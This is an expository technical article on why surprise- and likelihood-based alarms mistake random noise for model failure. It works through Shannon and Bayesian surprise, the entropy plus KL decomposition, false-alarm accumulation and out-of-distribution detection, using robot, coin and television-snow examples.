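# Why surprise and likelihood alarms mistake random noise for a failing model

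## What is a surprise alarm, and what must it tell apart?

A surprise alarm is a rule that signals possible failure in an agent's model of its world when a measure of surprise passes a threshold. An agent here is a program or robot that chooses actions. Before each observation, its model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the measure of surprise then compares those probabilities with what the agent observes. The simplest measure, Shannon surprise, is higher when the model gave the actual observation a lower probability. Bayesian surprise instead measures how far the observation shifts the agent's beliefs about the model itself.

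Such alarms need little extra computation, since the agent already has the predictions and the observations. But improbable things also happen when the model is right, because the world is partly random. An agent that cannot tell chance from model error may stop in front of a harmlessly flickering screen and keep relying on a door that is broken.

### How a model-based agent predicts

The usual formal description of planning with a model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For a given s and a, these probabilities form the agent's predictive distribution, the probabilities that its model gives to each possible next observation. The agent plans by looking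 for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward on average if those probabilities are correct. Many agents see only part of the state, such as a camera image. Their predictive distribution then covers the next image and may depend on everything seen so far.

A designer writes down the agent's probabilities or a learning algorithm estimates them, and both make mistakes. One remedy is to plan with many models at once. A robust agent takes the set of models it treats as possible, called the uncertainty set, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) states that this worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value if the true probabilities lie within a stated distance of the estimated ones.

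Sometimes the agent can find out which model in the set is the true one. Grand-Clément gives a small example with two candidate models, where one action always leads to a good state under the first model and always leads to a bad state under the second. A single try identifies the true model because each model predicts its outcome with certainty. If both models allowed both outcomes, a single try could not identify the true one.

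A Bayesian agent gives each candidate model a weight, revises the weights as data arrive, and predicts with the weighted average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show that this average hides how uncertain the agent is about which model is right. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair, while another knows nothing about the coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half, so their predictive distributions for the next toss are identical. The Shannon surprise of that toss is therefore the same for both, even though only the second agent has anything left to learn about the coin's bias.

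### Why the agent needs a warning

Some approaches to AI safety rest openly on a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems that carry a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a safety specification. The guarantee holds with respect to the world model. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, are blunt about the consequence: verification results are only as good as the models behind them, and if the real system differs from the model or drifts away from it, the proven properties lose their hold on reality. ("Alignment" in their title means the match between a model and the system it describes.)

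*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) illustrates this logic with a car. An offline proof establishes that the car, as modelled, never collides, and a monitor compares the real car's behaviour with the model. As long as the two agree, the proof applies to the real car. If they differ, the proof no longer rules out a collision, and a fallback controller takes over. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues for the same kind of check in robots that act on world models. Conclusions about their safety depend on assumptions about dynamics, state estimation and operating conditions, so those assumptions must be checked while the robot runs.

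The real environment can fall outside even a generous uncertainty set. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that walks along a line of cells. In the agent's model, a step goes the intended way with probability 0.75 and otherwise goes the opposite way. To allow for error, the uncertainty set includes any success probability from 0.65 to 0.85. In the real environment, wind pushes to the right, so steps to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and steps to the left with probability 0.55. Both probabilities are outside the set, so a worst-case guarantee computed from the set no longer applies.

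Kurečka and colleagues also give a precise definition of a correct model. A process is consistent with the model if, after every history that can occur, the true distribution of the next observation lies in the uncertainty set. For an agent with a single model, the predicted probabilities must equal the true ones. This definition compares distributions, but an agent never observes a distribution. Henzinger and colleagues distinguish the hidden history, which pairs each prediction with the true distribution, from the observed history, which pairs each prediction with one outcome and is all that an alarm can use.

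### Noise, ignorance and misspecification

Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise for short, is uncertainty from randomness that more data cannot remove, given what the agent can observe. The standard example is the toss of a fair coin, where even the best model can give only a probability of heads.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

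Misspecification means that no model the agent considers matches the true process. Kato, Tax and Loog (2023), in *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate it with a car at a fork in the road. The right prediction has two peaks, one for each branch. If the car's software can represent the direction of travel only as a single bell curve, the best curve centres on the average of the two branches, and the car steers between them. More driving data will not help, because no bell curve has two peaks. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty will not reveal the danger either, because it measures uncertainty about which bell curve to use, on the assumption that one of them is adequate.

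Researchers differ on whether epistemic uncertainty includes doubt about the class of models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman include it, but Kato and colleagues found other researchers who leave it out or never mention it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses a separate category, "ontological" uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) think the problem is more basic, and that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more distinct quantities than two terms can distinguish. Keeping misspecification separate is useful for studying alarms because an agent can learn which of its models is true, but if all of them are false, it can become very confident in the least bad one.

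An accurate model can also become wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine that someone replaces a coin partway through a series of tosses. An agent that assumes a fixed bias may have estimated it very precisely, but that estimate describes the old coin.

### Noise depends on the observer

The words "given what the agent can observe" matter in the definition of noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when a learner measures only one feature. In the overlap, the learner can only give probabilities. Measuring a second feature separates the classes, so what looked like chance was missing information. The same applies to the coin toss. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict its landing better than chance.

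Pseudo-random generators are the clearest example of how the same string can be noise to one observer and fully predictable to another, depending on what each knows and can compute. Such a generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short string of bits, the seed, into a much longer one. Anyone who has the program and the seed can compute every bit in advance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who lacks the seed and whose computing time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This observer cannot in practice distinguish a strong generator's output from true coin flips. The paper proves that, for this observer, a string of n bits has almost n bits of unpredictable content and almost no structure to learn, even though the seed that determines the whole string may be far shorter than n.

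"More data" is also ambiguous, because what an agent can learn depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with two regions and a hidden bit. In the first region, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the hidden bit. In the second, every observation equals the hidden bit. After a million observations in the first region, an agent is exactly as unsure about the second as it was at the start, though one observation there would remove all its doubt. Its uncertainty is ignorance, but if it never leaves the first region, that uncertainty persists like noise however much data it gathers. A plateau in learning is therefore weak evidence that only randomness remains.

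### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the alarm sounds although the model is right, and a miss occurs when it stays silent although the model is wrong. It is harder to avoid both errors than to avoid one, because an alarm that never sounds raises no false alarms and one that always sounds misses nothing. *Certified Control* (2021) describes this problem for a car that detects obstacles by laser in falling snow. If the car's monitor treats every reflection as an obstacle, the car brakes for snowflakes. A crude filter that discards the snowflakes may discard real obstacles too.

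Kurečka and colleagues require that, under every process consistent with the model, the probability of a false alarm *ever* sounding stays below a chosen level, however long the agent runs. The length of the run matters because a rule with a one in a hundred chance of a false alarm at each independent step would almost certainly sound within a thousand steps.

That limit does not prevent misses, as the windy line shows. Suppose a monitor records only the probability the model gave each outcome, not which outcome occurred. The agent steps left and right equally often, but steps to the right now slip 5% of the time and steps to the left 45%. The average is 25%, the same as the slip rate in the model. The model has the wrong slip rate for every step, yet this monitor cannot detect the error. If the agent goes left nine times in ten, the errors no longer cancel, and the same kind of monitor raises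 an alarm after about 1,200 steps. A monitor that also uses the agent's position before and after each step needs about 350. What an alarm can detect depends heavily on which features of the observations it uses.

### A robot in three places

In a simpler example, a robot has a model of three places. In the first, a screen shows one of 16 images, all equally likely. The second is a corridor, where the robot nearly always succeeds when it tries to move forward. The third has a door that should open on nine attempts in ten, but its mechanism has failed and it now opens on half of them.

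| Place | Model's prediction | True process | Should an alarm sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Each of 16 images has probability 1/16 | The same | No |
| Corridor | The robot advances with probability 0.99 | The same | No |
| Door | The door opens with probability 0.9 | It opens with probability 0.5 | Yes |

To the robot, the screen is pure noise. A pseudo-random generator may well produce the images, but the robot does not have the seed. Researchers who build curious agents call such a source of endless, unlearnable novelty a noisy TV. The corridor has a little noise, and the model predicts that the robot will occasionally fail to advance.

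The door is a different kind of problem. If the robot has only one model, with the figure fixed at 0.9, the broken mechanism is a case of misspecification. Widening the prediction to a range from 0.85 to 0.95 would not change that, because 0.5 is still outside the range. If the robot had given some weight from the start to the possibility of a half-working door, its problem would be ignorance, and repeated attempts would remove it.

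Only the door should raise an alarm, because the model is wrong only about the door. But no single event at the door contradicts the model, which gives the door a one in ten chance of staying shut. Each image on the screen had only a one in sixteen chance of appearing, so an alarm that responds to improbable observations has more to respond to at the screen, where the model is right, than at the door.

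## Why does a correct model of a random process look broken?

Shannon surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual observation. In base 2, it is measured in bits. An outcome that the model predicted with certainty has a surprise of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and 1/4 gives 2 bits. Engineers also call surprise negative log-likelihood, and they train many predictive models by minimising it.

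*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 measures of surprise and notes that Shannon surprise depends only on the probability the agent gave to what it actually observed. An outcome with probability 1/16 therefore has a surprise of 4 bits whether the model gave the other 15/16 to a single alternative or split it equally among 15. In the first case something unusual has happened, but in the second an outcome this improbable was certain to occur.

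Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, illustrate the problem with a dartboard on which a dart is equally likely to land anywhere. Someone who knows this understands the process completely and learns nothing from another throw, yet every throw has a high Shannon surprise. The value also depends on how finely the board is divided. Each throw has a surprise of about 4.3 bits with 20 equal regions and about 10 bits with 1,000, although the person understands the process equally well in both cases. Chhibber, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perception of Surprise*, describe the flaw as treating "unlikely" as if it meant "unexpected". They give the example of a black cat on a white bench, which is an unlikely sight but wouldn't astonish anyone.

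### Average surprise is noise plus error

One observation reveals little about a model, so consider the average surprise over many. Let p(x) be the true probability of outcome x, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The surprise of x has two parts:

−log q(x) = −log p(x) + log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first part is the surprise that x would have under a perfect model. The second is the difference that the model's error about x makes, and it can be positive or negative. Outcome x occurs with frequency p(x), so averaging both parts with those frequencies gives the average surprise:

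average surprise = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the true process, measures its noise. KL(p‖q), the KL divergence from the truth to the model, is never negative and is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) derives the same identity for a model of molecules and calls the two quantities the "intrinsic term" and the "mismatch term".

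A surprise alarm is meant to detect mismatch, but it has only the sum to work with. No model can bring its average surprise below the entropy of the process. A perfect model of something noisy can therefore have a higher average surprise than a bad model of something quiet, as it does for the robot with the screen, the corridor and the broken door:

| Place | Surprise of each outcome (bits) | Entropy | KL divergence | Average surprise |
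|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 4 for every image | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Corridor | 0.01 if the robot advances, 6.64 if it does not | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Door | 0.15 if it opens, 3.32 if it stays shut | 1 | 0.74 | 1.74 |

The broken door has less than half the average surprise of the screen. The fault raised the door's average by 1.27 bits, from 0.47 bits while the mechanism worked, but only 0.74 bits of that increase is mismatch. The other 0.53 bits were added because the door became more random, since a door that opens half the time is harder to predict than one that opens nine times in ten.

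The sum can also hide an error completely. Suppose the screen freezes on one image, but the model still gives each image a probability of 1/16. The entropy falls from 4 bits to 0 and the divergence rises from 0 to 4, so the surprise stays at 4 bits at every step. An error can even lower the average surprise. If someone repaired the door so that it always opened, the model's 0.9 probability that it opens would be wrong, but the average surprise would drop from 0.47 bits to 0.15.

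An average over all the robot's steps also depends on where it spends them. Suppose the robot spends half its steps at the screen and half at the working door, and the average is 2.23 bits. The door then breaks, and for unrelated reasons the robot starts spending only a fifth of its steps at the screen. The new average is 2.19 bits, slightly lower than before the fault.

### Squared prediction error has the same flaw

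Many agents predict quantities such as distances or pixel brightness, and their designers measure surprise by the squared difference between prediction and observation. This looks like a different measure, but under a common assumption it is Shannon surprise on another scale. Suppose the model's prediction for a reading y is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean m and a fixed variance s². In natural logarithms, the Shannon surprise of y is:

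(y − m)² / (2s²) + ½ log(2πs²)

Because s² is fixed, the second term is a constant, and the first is the squared error multiplied by a constant. Every threshold on squared error therefore corresponds to a threshold on Shannon surprise, so the two alarms sound at the same moments. Modirshanechi and colleagues give the result for readings with several components, provided that the model treats the components as independent with equal variance. They prove a similar equivalence for "state prediction error", which is one minus the probability of the observed outcome. The state prediction error is 0.9 for the shut door, 0.94 for a screen image and 0.99 for a failure in the corridor, which is the same order as their surprise in bits.

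Average squared error also combines noise with the model's mistake. It equals the true variance of the readings plus the squared difference between the true mean and the predicted mean. Suppose one sensor's readings have a variance of 4 and the model predicts their mean exactly, so the average squared error is 4. A second sensor's readings have a variance of 1 and the model's prediction is off by 1.5, so the average squared error is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. An alarm based on squared error would flag the first sensor sooner, even though the model is wrong only about the second.

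Shannon surprise and squared error are no longer equivalent when a model predicts a different variance for each situation. Unlike raw squared error, Shannon surprise then divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so a large error counts for less where the model predicted a wide scatter.

### No threshold catches the door and spares the screen

The table shows how often the alarm would sound in each place if it went off whenever the surprise of a single observation exceeded a threshold.

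| Threshold | Screen (model right) | Corridor (model right) | Door (model wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | At every image | Once in 100 steps | On half of all attempts |
| 3.5 bits | At every image | Once in 100 steps | Never |
| 5 bits | Never | Once in 100 steps | Never |

With a threshold of 3 bits, the alarm sounds at the door, but it also sounds continuously at the screen. At 3.5 bits, it misses the door and still sounds at every image. At 5 bits, it no longer sounds at the screen, and the only remaining alarms come from the corridor, where nothing is wrong.

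No threshold works, because it would have to be below 3.32 bits to flag the door and at least 4 bits to avoid flagging the screen.

Averaging the surprise over many steps in each place would prevent false alarms in the corridor, where the average is 0.08 bits, far below the door's 1.74. The screen would still cause false alarms because its average is 4 bits. A separate threshold for each place could work in this example, but the designer would need to know how much surprise is normal in each one. Subtracting the model's own expected surprise is an attempt to account for that normal level automatically.

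### Correct models predict rare events

False alarms in the corridor, unlike those at the screen, come from rare failures that the model predicts. Most steps there have almost no surprise, but the model gives each attempt a 1% chance of failing. It therefore predicts about 100 failures in 10,000 attempts, and seeing none would be strong evidence against it. Yet each failure has a surprise of 6.64 bits, the highest of any event in the robot's world.

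A correct model's false-alarm rate is the total probability of *all* outcomes beyond the alarm threshold. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues set the threshold for Shannon surprise at a value that corresponds to a likelihood of 5%, but this does not mean that a correct model will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. In the corridor, an alarm that sounds for any outcome with a probability below 5% has a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a screen with 32 equally likely images, each image has a probability of about 3%, so the same alarm has a false-alarm rate of 100%.

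The false alarm rate for Gaussian noise is well known because factories have long used this kind of alarm. On a control chart, an engineer plots measurements of a production process and investigates any point more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance is fixed, this rule is equivalent to a threshold on squared error, and therefore on Shannon surprise. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that such a point means either that the process has changed or that an unchanged process has produced an unlucky sample. If the measurements are Gaussian, an unchanged process has a 0.27% chance of producing such a point at each measurement. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, converts this into an average of one false alarm every 370 points.

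### Small error rates add up

A rate of 0.27% sounds low, but an agent may make many predictions every second. If each step has an independent false-alarm probability a, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is:

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63% after 1,000 steps and more than 99% after 5,000. A robot that makes ten predictions a second completes 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

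One remedy is to lower the false alarm rate per step. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps at 5%, the rate must be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. A longer run needs an even lower rate, and if the steps are independent and the run has no fixed end, any constant rate above zero eventually produces a false alarm. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) notes that the usual corrections for multiple tests do not carry over directly, because nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be. It proposes limiting the probability of a false alarm within a moving window of time. This guarantee is weaker than the one Kurečka and colleagues require, which covers the entire run.

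Some monitors in use today don't account for this problem. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examines how companies monitor the language models that grade their products' answers. A common method compares the grader's scores with human scores over a rolling window and repeats a statistical test, nominally with a 5% error rate, each time a new score arrives. In Li's tests, this method raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. When there was a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change. Successive windows share most of their data, so the formula for independent steps does not apply, but false alarms still accumulate.

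Small samples can also cause false alarms, because random scatter can make a day's data look different from the reference data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which each day's data came from the same unchanged set of income records. One popular measure, the population stability index, compares a histogram of the day's data with a reference histogram. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than one with 250 or more. The other four detectors Singh tested averaged between 0.4 and 3 days of false alarms with 50 records a day.

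Adding up surprise over time can make the problem worse. Even under a perfect model, each step adds the entropy of the process on average, so the total for a noisy process will eventually pass any fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which discards all earlier data once the observations since the last alarm have a joint probability below 0.1. Under that rule, a fair coin triggers an alarm by its fourth toss, because any sequence of four tosses has a probability of 1/16. The 16-image screen triggers one at the first image.

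Wang and colleagues applied the rule to a simulated map of air pollution that an agent had to estimate from a few moving sensors. The alarm sounded constantly and left the agent with very little data. The average estimation error was 3 to 37 times as high as with the same sampling strategies without the rule. The pollution really was changing, as new sources appeared and wind spread the pollutants, so many of these alarms were not strictly false. But the coin example shows that the alarm would have kept sounding even if nothing had changed.

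### Quieting the noisy places hides faults in the quiet ones

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also hide real failures. With a threshold of T bits, the alarm ignores every outcome to which the model gave a probability of at least 2⁻ᵀ. A threshold of 4 bits is just enough to stop the false alarms from the screen, but the alarm then ignores every outcome with a probability of at least 1/16. The model gave each failure of the door to open a probability of 0.1, so each one has a surprise of only 3.32 bits. If the door jammed completely, the robot could push against it for ever without setting off the alarm.

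The more random the noise, the higher the alarm's threshold must be. If the screen had 100 pixels, each black or white at random, every image would have a surprise of 100 bits. To ignore those images, the alarm would have to ignore any event that the model gave a probability above about 1 in 10³⁰, which includes everything that could happen in the corridor or at the door.

Singh reports the same trade-off for drift detectors, with stricter thresholds reducing both false alarms and detections. The evidence for fewer false alarms is weak, though, because the paper's detailed false-alarm counts are the same under the standard and stricter thresholds.

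Research on image models provides better evidence of misses. Engineers train a model on one collection of images and hope that other kinds of images will have higher surprise. In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) set out to explain why they often don't. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) Earlier researchers had found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave *lower* surprise to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Models trained on the house numbers did not give lower surprise to CIFAR-10 photographs. Models trained on pictures of clothing gave lower surprise to handwritten digits, and single-colour images had very low surprise.

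Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem apply the identity to the new images, whose average surprise is their own entropy plus the divergence from them to the model. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they presumably have much lower entropy. If the difference in entropy is larger than the difference in divergence, the house numbers have lower surprise on average. This can happen even when the model describes its training data perfectly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show that the result extends to most individual pairs of images when surprise varies little within each collection.

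This explanation was theoretical, since they ran no experiments and entropy is hard to estimate for images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested it by adding random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. They measured how often a randomly chosen house number had a higher surprise than a randomly chosen photograph. Guessing would give 50%, and earlier work had found values below 10% for clean images. As they added more noise, the figure rose steadily and came close to 100%, though the total amount of noise was still small.

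The experiment fits the entropy explanation but does not isolate the effect of entropy, because the static may also have increased the divergence by making the images less like anything in the training data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem doubt that entropy fully explains the failure. If house numbers could never occur among the photographs, a perfect model of the photographs would give them zero probability and therefore infinite surprise. Real models give them low surprise, so part of the failure probably comes from errors in the models.

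## Does Bayesian surprise avoid the mistake?

Each toss of a fair coin has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit, however well the agent knows the coin. Bayesian surprise instead measures how much each observation changes the agent's beliefs. Once the agent understands a random process, further observations don't change its beliefs, so noise should stop setting off the alarm.

Before an observation D, the agent gives each candidate model M a weight P(M), and Bayes' theorem turns this into a new weight P(M | D) afterwards. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise as the KL divergence between the new weights and the old:

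Bayesian surprise = sum over all M of P(M | D) log [P(M | D) / P(M)]

The result is zero if the observation leaves every weight unchanged. Itti and Baldi use base-2 logarithms and call the unit a "wow". Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

By Bayes' theorem, the ratio P(M | D) / P(M) equals the probability that model M gave the observation, divided by the agent's overall probability for it. A model therefore gains weight only if it predicted the observation better than the models did on average. Suppose an agent has two models, and both gave an observation a probability of one in a million. The observation's Shannon surprise is 13.8 nats, but its Bayesian surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi use a case like this to criticise outlier detection, which would direct attention to the observation even though it cannot help the agent choose between its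 models. *Novelty or Surprise?* repeats the example and leaves open which measure is closer to surprise in animals.

### Television snow

The usual illustration is television snow, the random flicker on a set with no signal. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, asks how "the most boring of all television programs" can carry the most Shannon information. Baldi answers that snow surprises a viewer only at first, when it may signal a storm or a military coup. After a few seconds the viewer expects random pixels, and further frames don't change the viewer's beliefs. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, distinguish the level of channels from the level of pixels. The viewer soon concludes that the channel is showing snow, but Shannon surprise stays high at the pixel level because no frame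 helps to predict the next.

The arithmetic supports Baldi if the viewer already has a model of snow. Suppose the picture has 640 by 480 pixels, each black or white, and the viewer gives a lost signal a probability of 1 in 1,000. The snow model treats every pixel as a fair coin toss, so each frame has a Shannon surprise of 307,200 bits. The first frame is almost impossible under any model of an ordinary programme, so the probability of the snow model rises from 0.001 to nearly 1. The Bayesian surprise is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for the first frame and almost zero for the second.

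Itti and Baldi also tested the measure on human attention. They tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips of street scenes, television and games, then compared where they looked with maps of six properties of the image. The entropy map highlighted many places at once and predicted gaze rather poorly. The map of Bayesian surprise was sparser. It scored 60% better than entropy and nearly 20% better than the next best map, which marked outliers. The experiment is good evidence that Bayesian surprise filters out visual clutter much as people do, but it did not test whether the measure can detect a failing model.

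### A fair coin stops being surprising

Take an agent that considers every bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, equally likely. Its belief has a density of 1 everywhere. After one head, the density at bias θ becomes 2θ, because a coin with a higher chance of heads was more likely to produce that result. The Bayesian surprise is the average of log 2θ under the new belief:

∫ 2θ log(2θ) dθ = log 2 − ½ ≈ 0.19 nats

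Baldi's 2002 paper reverses the order of the two beliefs in the KL divergence, which gives 0.31 nats for the same toss. Modirshanechi and colleagues also use that order. The difference between the two versions shrinks as data accumulate.

The next table gives the surprise of one more toss when half the tosses so far came up heads.

| Tosses so far | Shannon surprise (nats) | Bayesian surprise (nats) |
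|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.0005 |

After n tosses, the expected Bayesian surprise is roughly 1/(2n). The agent's belief is then close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and one more toss shifts its centre by about 1/(2n), or 1/√n standard deviations. For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, which is 1/(2n). Baldi derives the same kind of decline for coin tosses and for Gaussian readings with an unknown mean.

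On a fair coin, then, Bayesian surprise shrinks toward zero as the tosses accumulate, while Shannon surprise does not. An alarm on Bayesian surprise with a threshold of 0.01 nats would stop going off after about 50 tosses.

### Learning sets off the alarm too

The first toss in the table was ordinary noise, yet it had the highest Bayesian surprise. An agent with uncertain beliefs changes them a lot in response to chance results, because it cannot yet tell that they are due to chance. Its alarm sounds even though the true process is among its candidates and nothing has failed.

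This phase lasts longer when the model has more unknown quantities. With k of them, the expected Bayesian surprise after n observations is roughly k/(2n). The robot's screen with 16 images has 15 unknown probabilities, since the last one follows from the others. If the robot starts with no idea how often each image appears, the first image has a Bayesian surprise of 0.39 nats. After 160 images, ten of each, the next one still has 0.042 nats, about as much as the next toss of a coin after ten tosses.

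Baldi's "few seconds" depend on the viewer having a very simple model of television snow. Suppose the viewer must instead learn separately how often each of the 307,200 pixels is white. After 1,000 frames, or about half a minute at 30 frames a second, each new frame still has a Bayesian surprise of about 150 nats. The surprise takes about 85 minutes to fall to 1 nat. A neural network that predicts images may have millions of unknown parameters, and agents with learned world models can only approximate the change in their beliefs.

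### Settled beliefs hide real errors

The robot's broken door shows the opposite problem, a real failure that Bayesian surprise misses. If the robot has a single model, in which the door opens with probability 0.9, it has no weights to revise, so the Bayesian surprise is zero at every attempt, before and after the mechanism fails.

A robot that learns does only slightly better. Suppose it initially treats every probability of a door opening as equally likely, and the door then opens on 900 of 1,000 attempts. The mechanism now fails, and the door opens half the time. The first time the door stays shut after that, the Bayesian surprise is 0.0044 nats, less than a fortieth of the value for the first toss of a new coin. A threshold low enough to detect the failure from this would also trigger an alarm at each of the first hundred or so tosses of every new coin. The robot is also slow to correct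 its estimate of how often the door opens, which is still 70% after another 1,000 attempts.

Wang and colleagues call this behaviour "stubborn". Their example is the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for a particle of its class. A physicist with firm beliefs about such lifespans, based on a lot of data, would hardly change them after one exception, so the discovery would have little Bayesian surprise.

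With enough attempts, the stubborn agent at the door would eventually bring its estimate close to 0.5. But no amount of data helps an agent that cannot represent the pattern. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails, but the agent assumes that every toss is independent. The agent counts equal numbers of each and becomes ever more certain that the coin is fair. After 1,000 tosses, its Bayesian surprise is about 0.0005 nats, the same as for a truly fair coin. Yet it still gives heads a probability of one half on every toss, although anyone who had noticed the pattern could predict each result.

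An agent that let each toss depend on the one before would discover the alternation, and its Bayesian surprise would also fall towards zero. Low surprise therefore cannot distinguish an agent that has learned the pattern from one that has missed it. Baldi warns explicitly that low surprise means only that the data no longer change the agent's beliefs about the models in its class, all of which may still be bad.

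### When every candidate is wrong

Misspecification can also make Bayesian surprise persist. Suppose the agent considers only two biases, 0.3 and 0.7, but the coin is fair. The log-odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the 0.7 model's weight to the 0.3 model's weight, rise by log(7/3), or about 0.85, with each head and fall by the same amount with each tail, so they follow a random walk with no drift.

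Whenever heads and tails are equal in number, the agent gives both models equal weight, and the next toss has a Bayesian surprise of 0.082 nats. Such ties occur on average about 24 times in the first 1,000 tosses and 79 times in the first 10,000, so the surprise keeps returning, but less and less often. Between ties, the agent can become extremely confident in one of the two wrong models. After 1,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 25, which gives that model odds of more than a billion to one.

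Each return of surprise looks like ordinary learning, as if new evidence had begun to favour the other model, so the value doesn't indicate that both models are wrong. Surprise also keeps returning only because the true bias lies exactly halfway between the two models. If the bias were 0.6, the log-odds would drift towards the 0.7 model, and the agent would soon be certain of it. Its Bayesian surprise would then vanish, even though its predictions were still wrong.

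### Forgetting keeps noise surprising

One remedy for stubbornness is to give old data less weight. Suppose an agent reduces its past counts by 5% before each toss, so it never remembers the equivalent of more than 20 tosses. Its average Bayesian surprise for a fair coin then levels off at about 0.025 nats, because the agent keeps relearning what it has forgotten. That is fifty times the value for an agent that remembers 1,000 tosses.

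In the door example, the short memory raises the surprise of the first failure from 0.0044 to about 0.21 nats. But a working door also stays shut on one attempt in ten, and those harmless failures produce about the same surprise, so the agent now reacts to the noise as well as the fault.

In Modirshanechi and colleagues' framework, an agent forgets because it expects the world to change abruptly at times. Each step has some probability of such a change, after which the agent's starting belief applies again. The agent therefore has reason to mix a little of its starting belief into its current one before each observation, so its beliefs never settle completely. The framework has two versions of Bayesian surprise, and the old belief includes this mixing in only one of them.

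### Comparing current beliefs with a fresh start

Bayesian surprise is only one of several measures that take the agent's beliefs into account. Modirshanechi and colleagues sort their 18 definitions into four categories according to the quantity that each one measures:

| Category | Examples | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Shannon surprise, state prediction error, squared error | How improbable the observation was, or how far it was from the prediction |
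| Change-point detection | Bayes factor surprise | How much better the starting belief predicts the observation than the current belief does |
| Confidence correction | Confidence-corrected surprise | How strongly the observation conflicts with the current belief, given how firm that belief is |
| Information gain | Bayesian surprise, postdictive surprise | How far the observation moves the agent's beliefs, or its predictions |

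Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments*, introduced Bayes factor surprise for worlds that change suddenly. It is a ratio:

Bayes factor surprise = probability under the starting belief / probability under the current belief

A value above 1 is evidence that something has changed. Liakoni and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference in such a world uses this ratio, the Bayes factor surprise S, to balance forgetting against learning. If c is the probability of a change at each step and m = c/(1 − c), then the probability after the observation that a change has just occurred is mS/(1 + mS). The agent's new belief gives this weight to a fresh start from the initial belief, and the remaining weight to an ordinary update of the current one.

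Suppose the robot's starting belief makes all outcomes in a place equally likely, and its current belief is the model from the earlier examples:

| Outcome | Starting belief | Current belief | Bayes factor surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen: any image | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Corridor: robot advances | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Corridor: robot fails to advance | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Door: opens | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
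| Door: stays shut | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |

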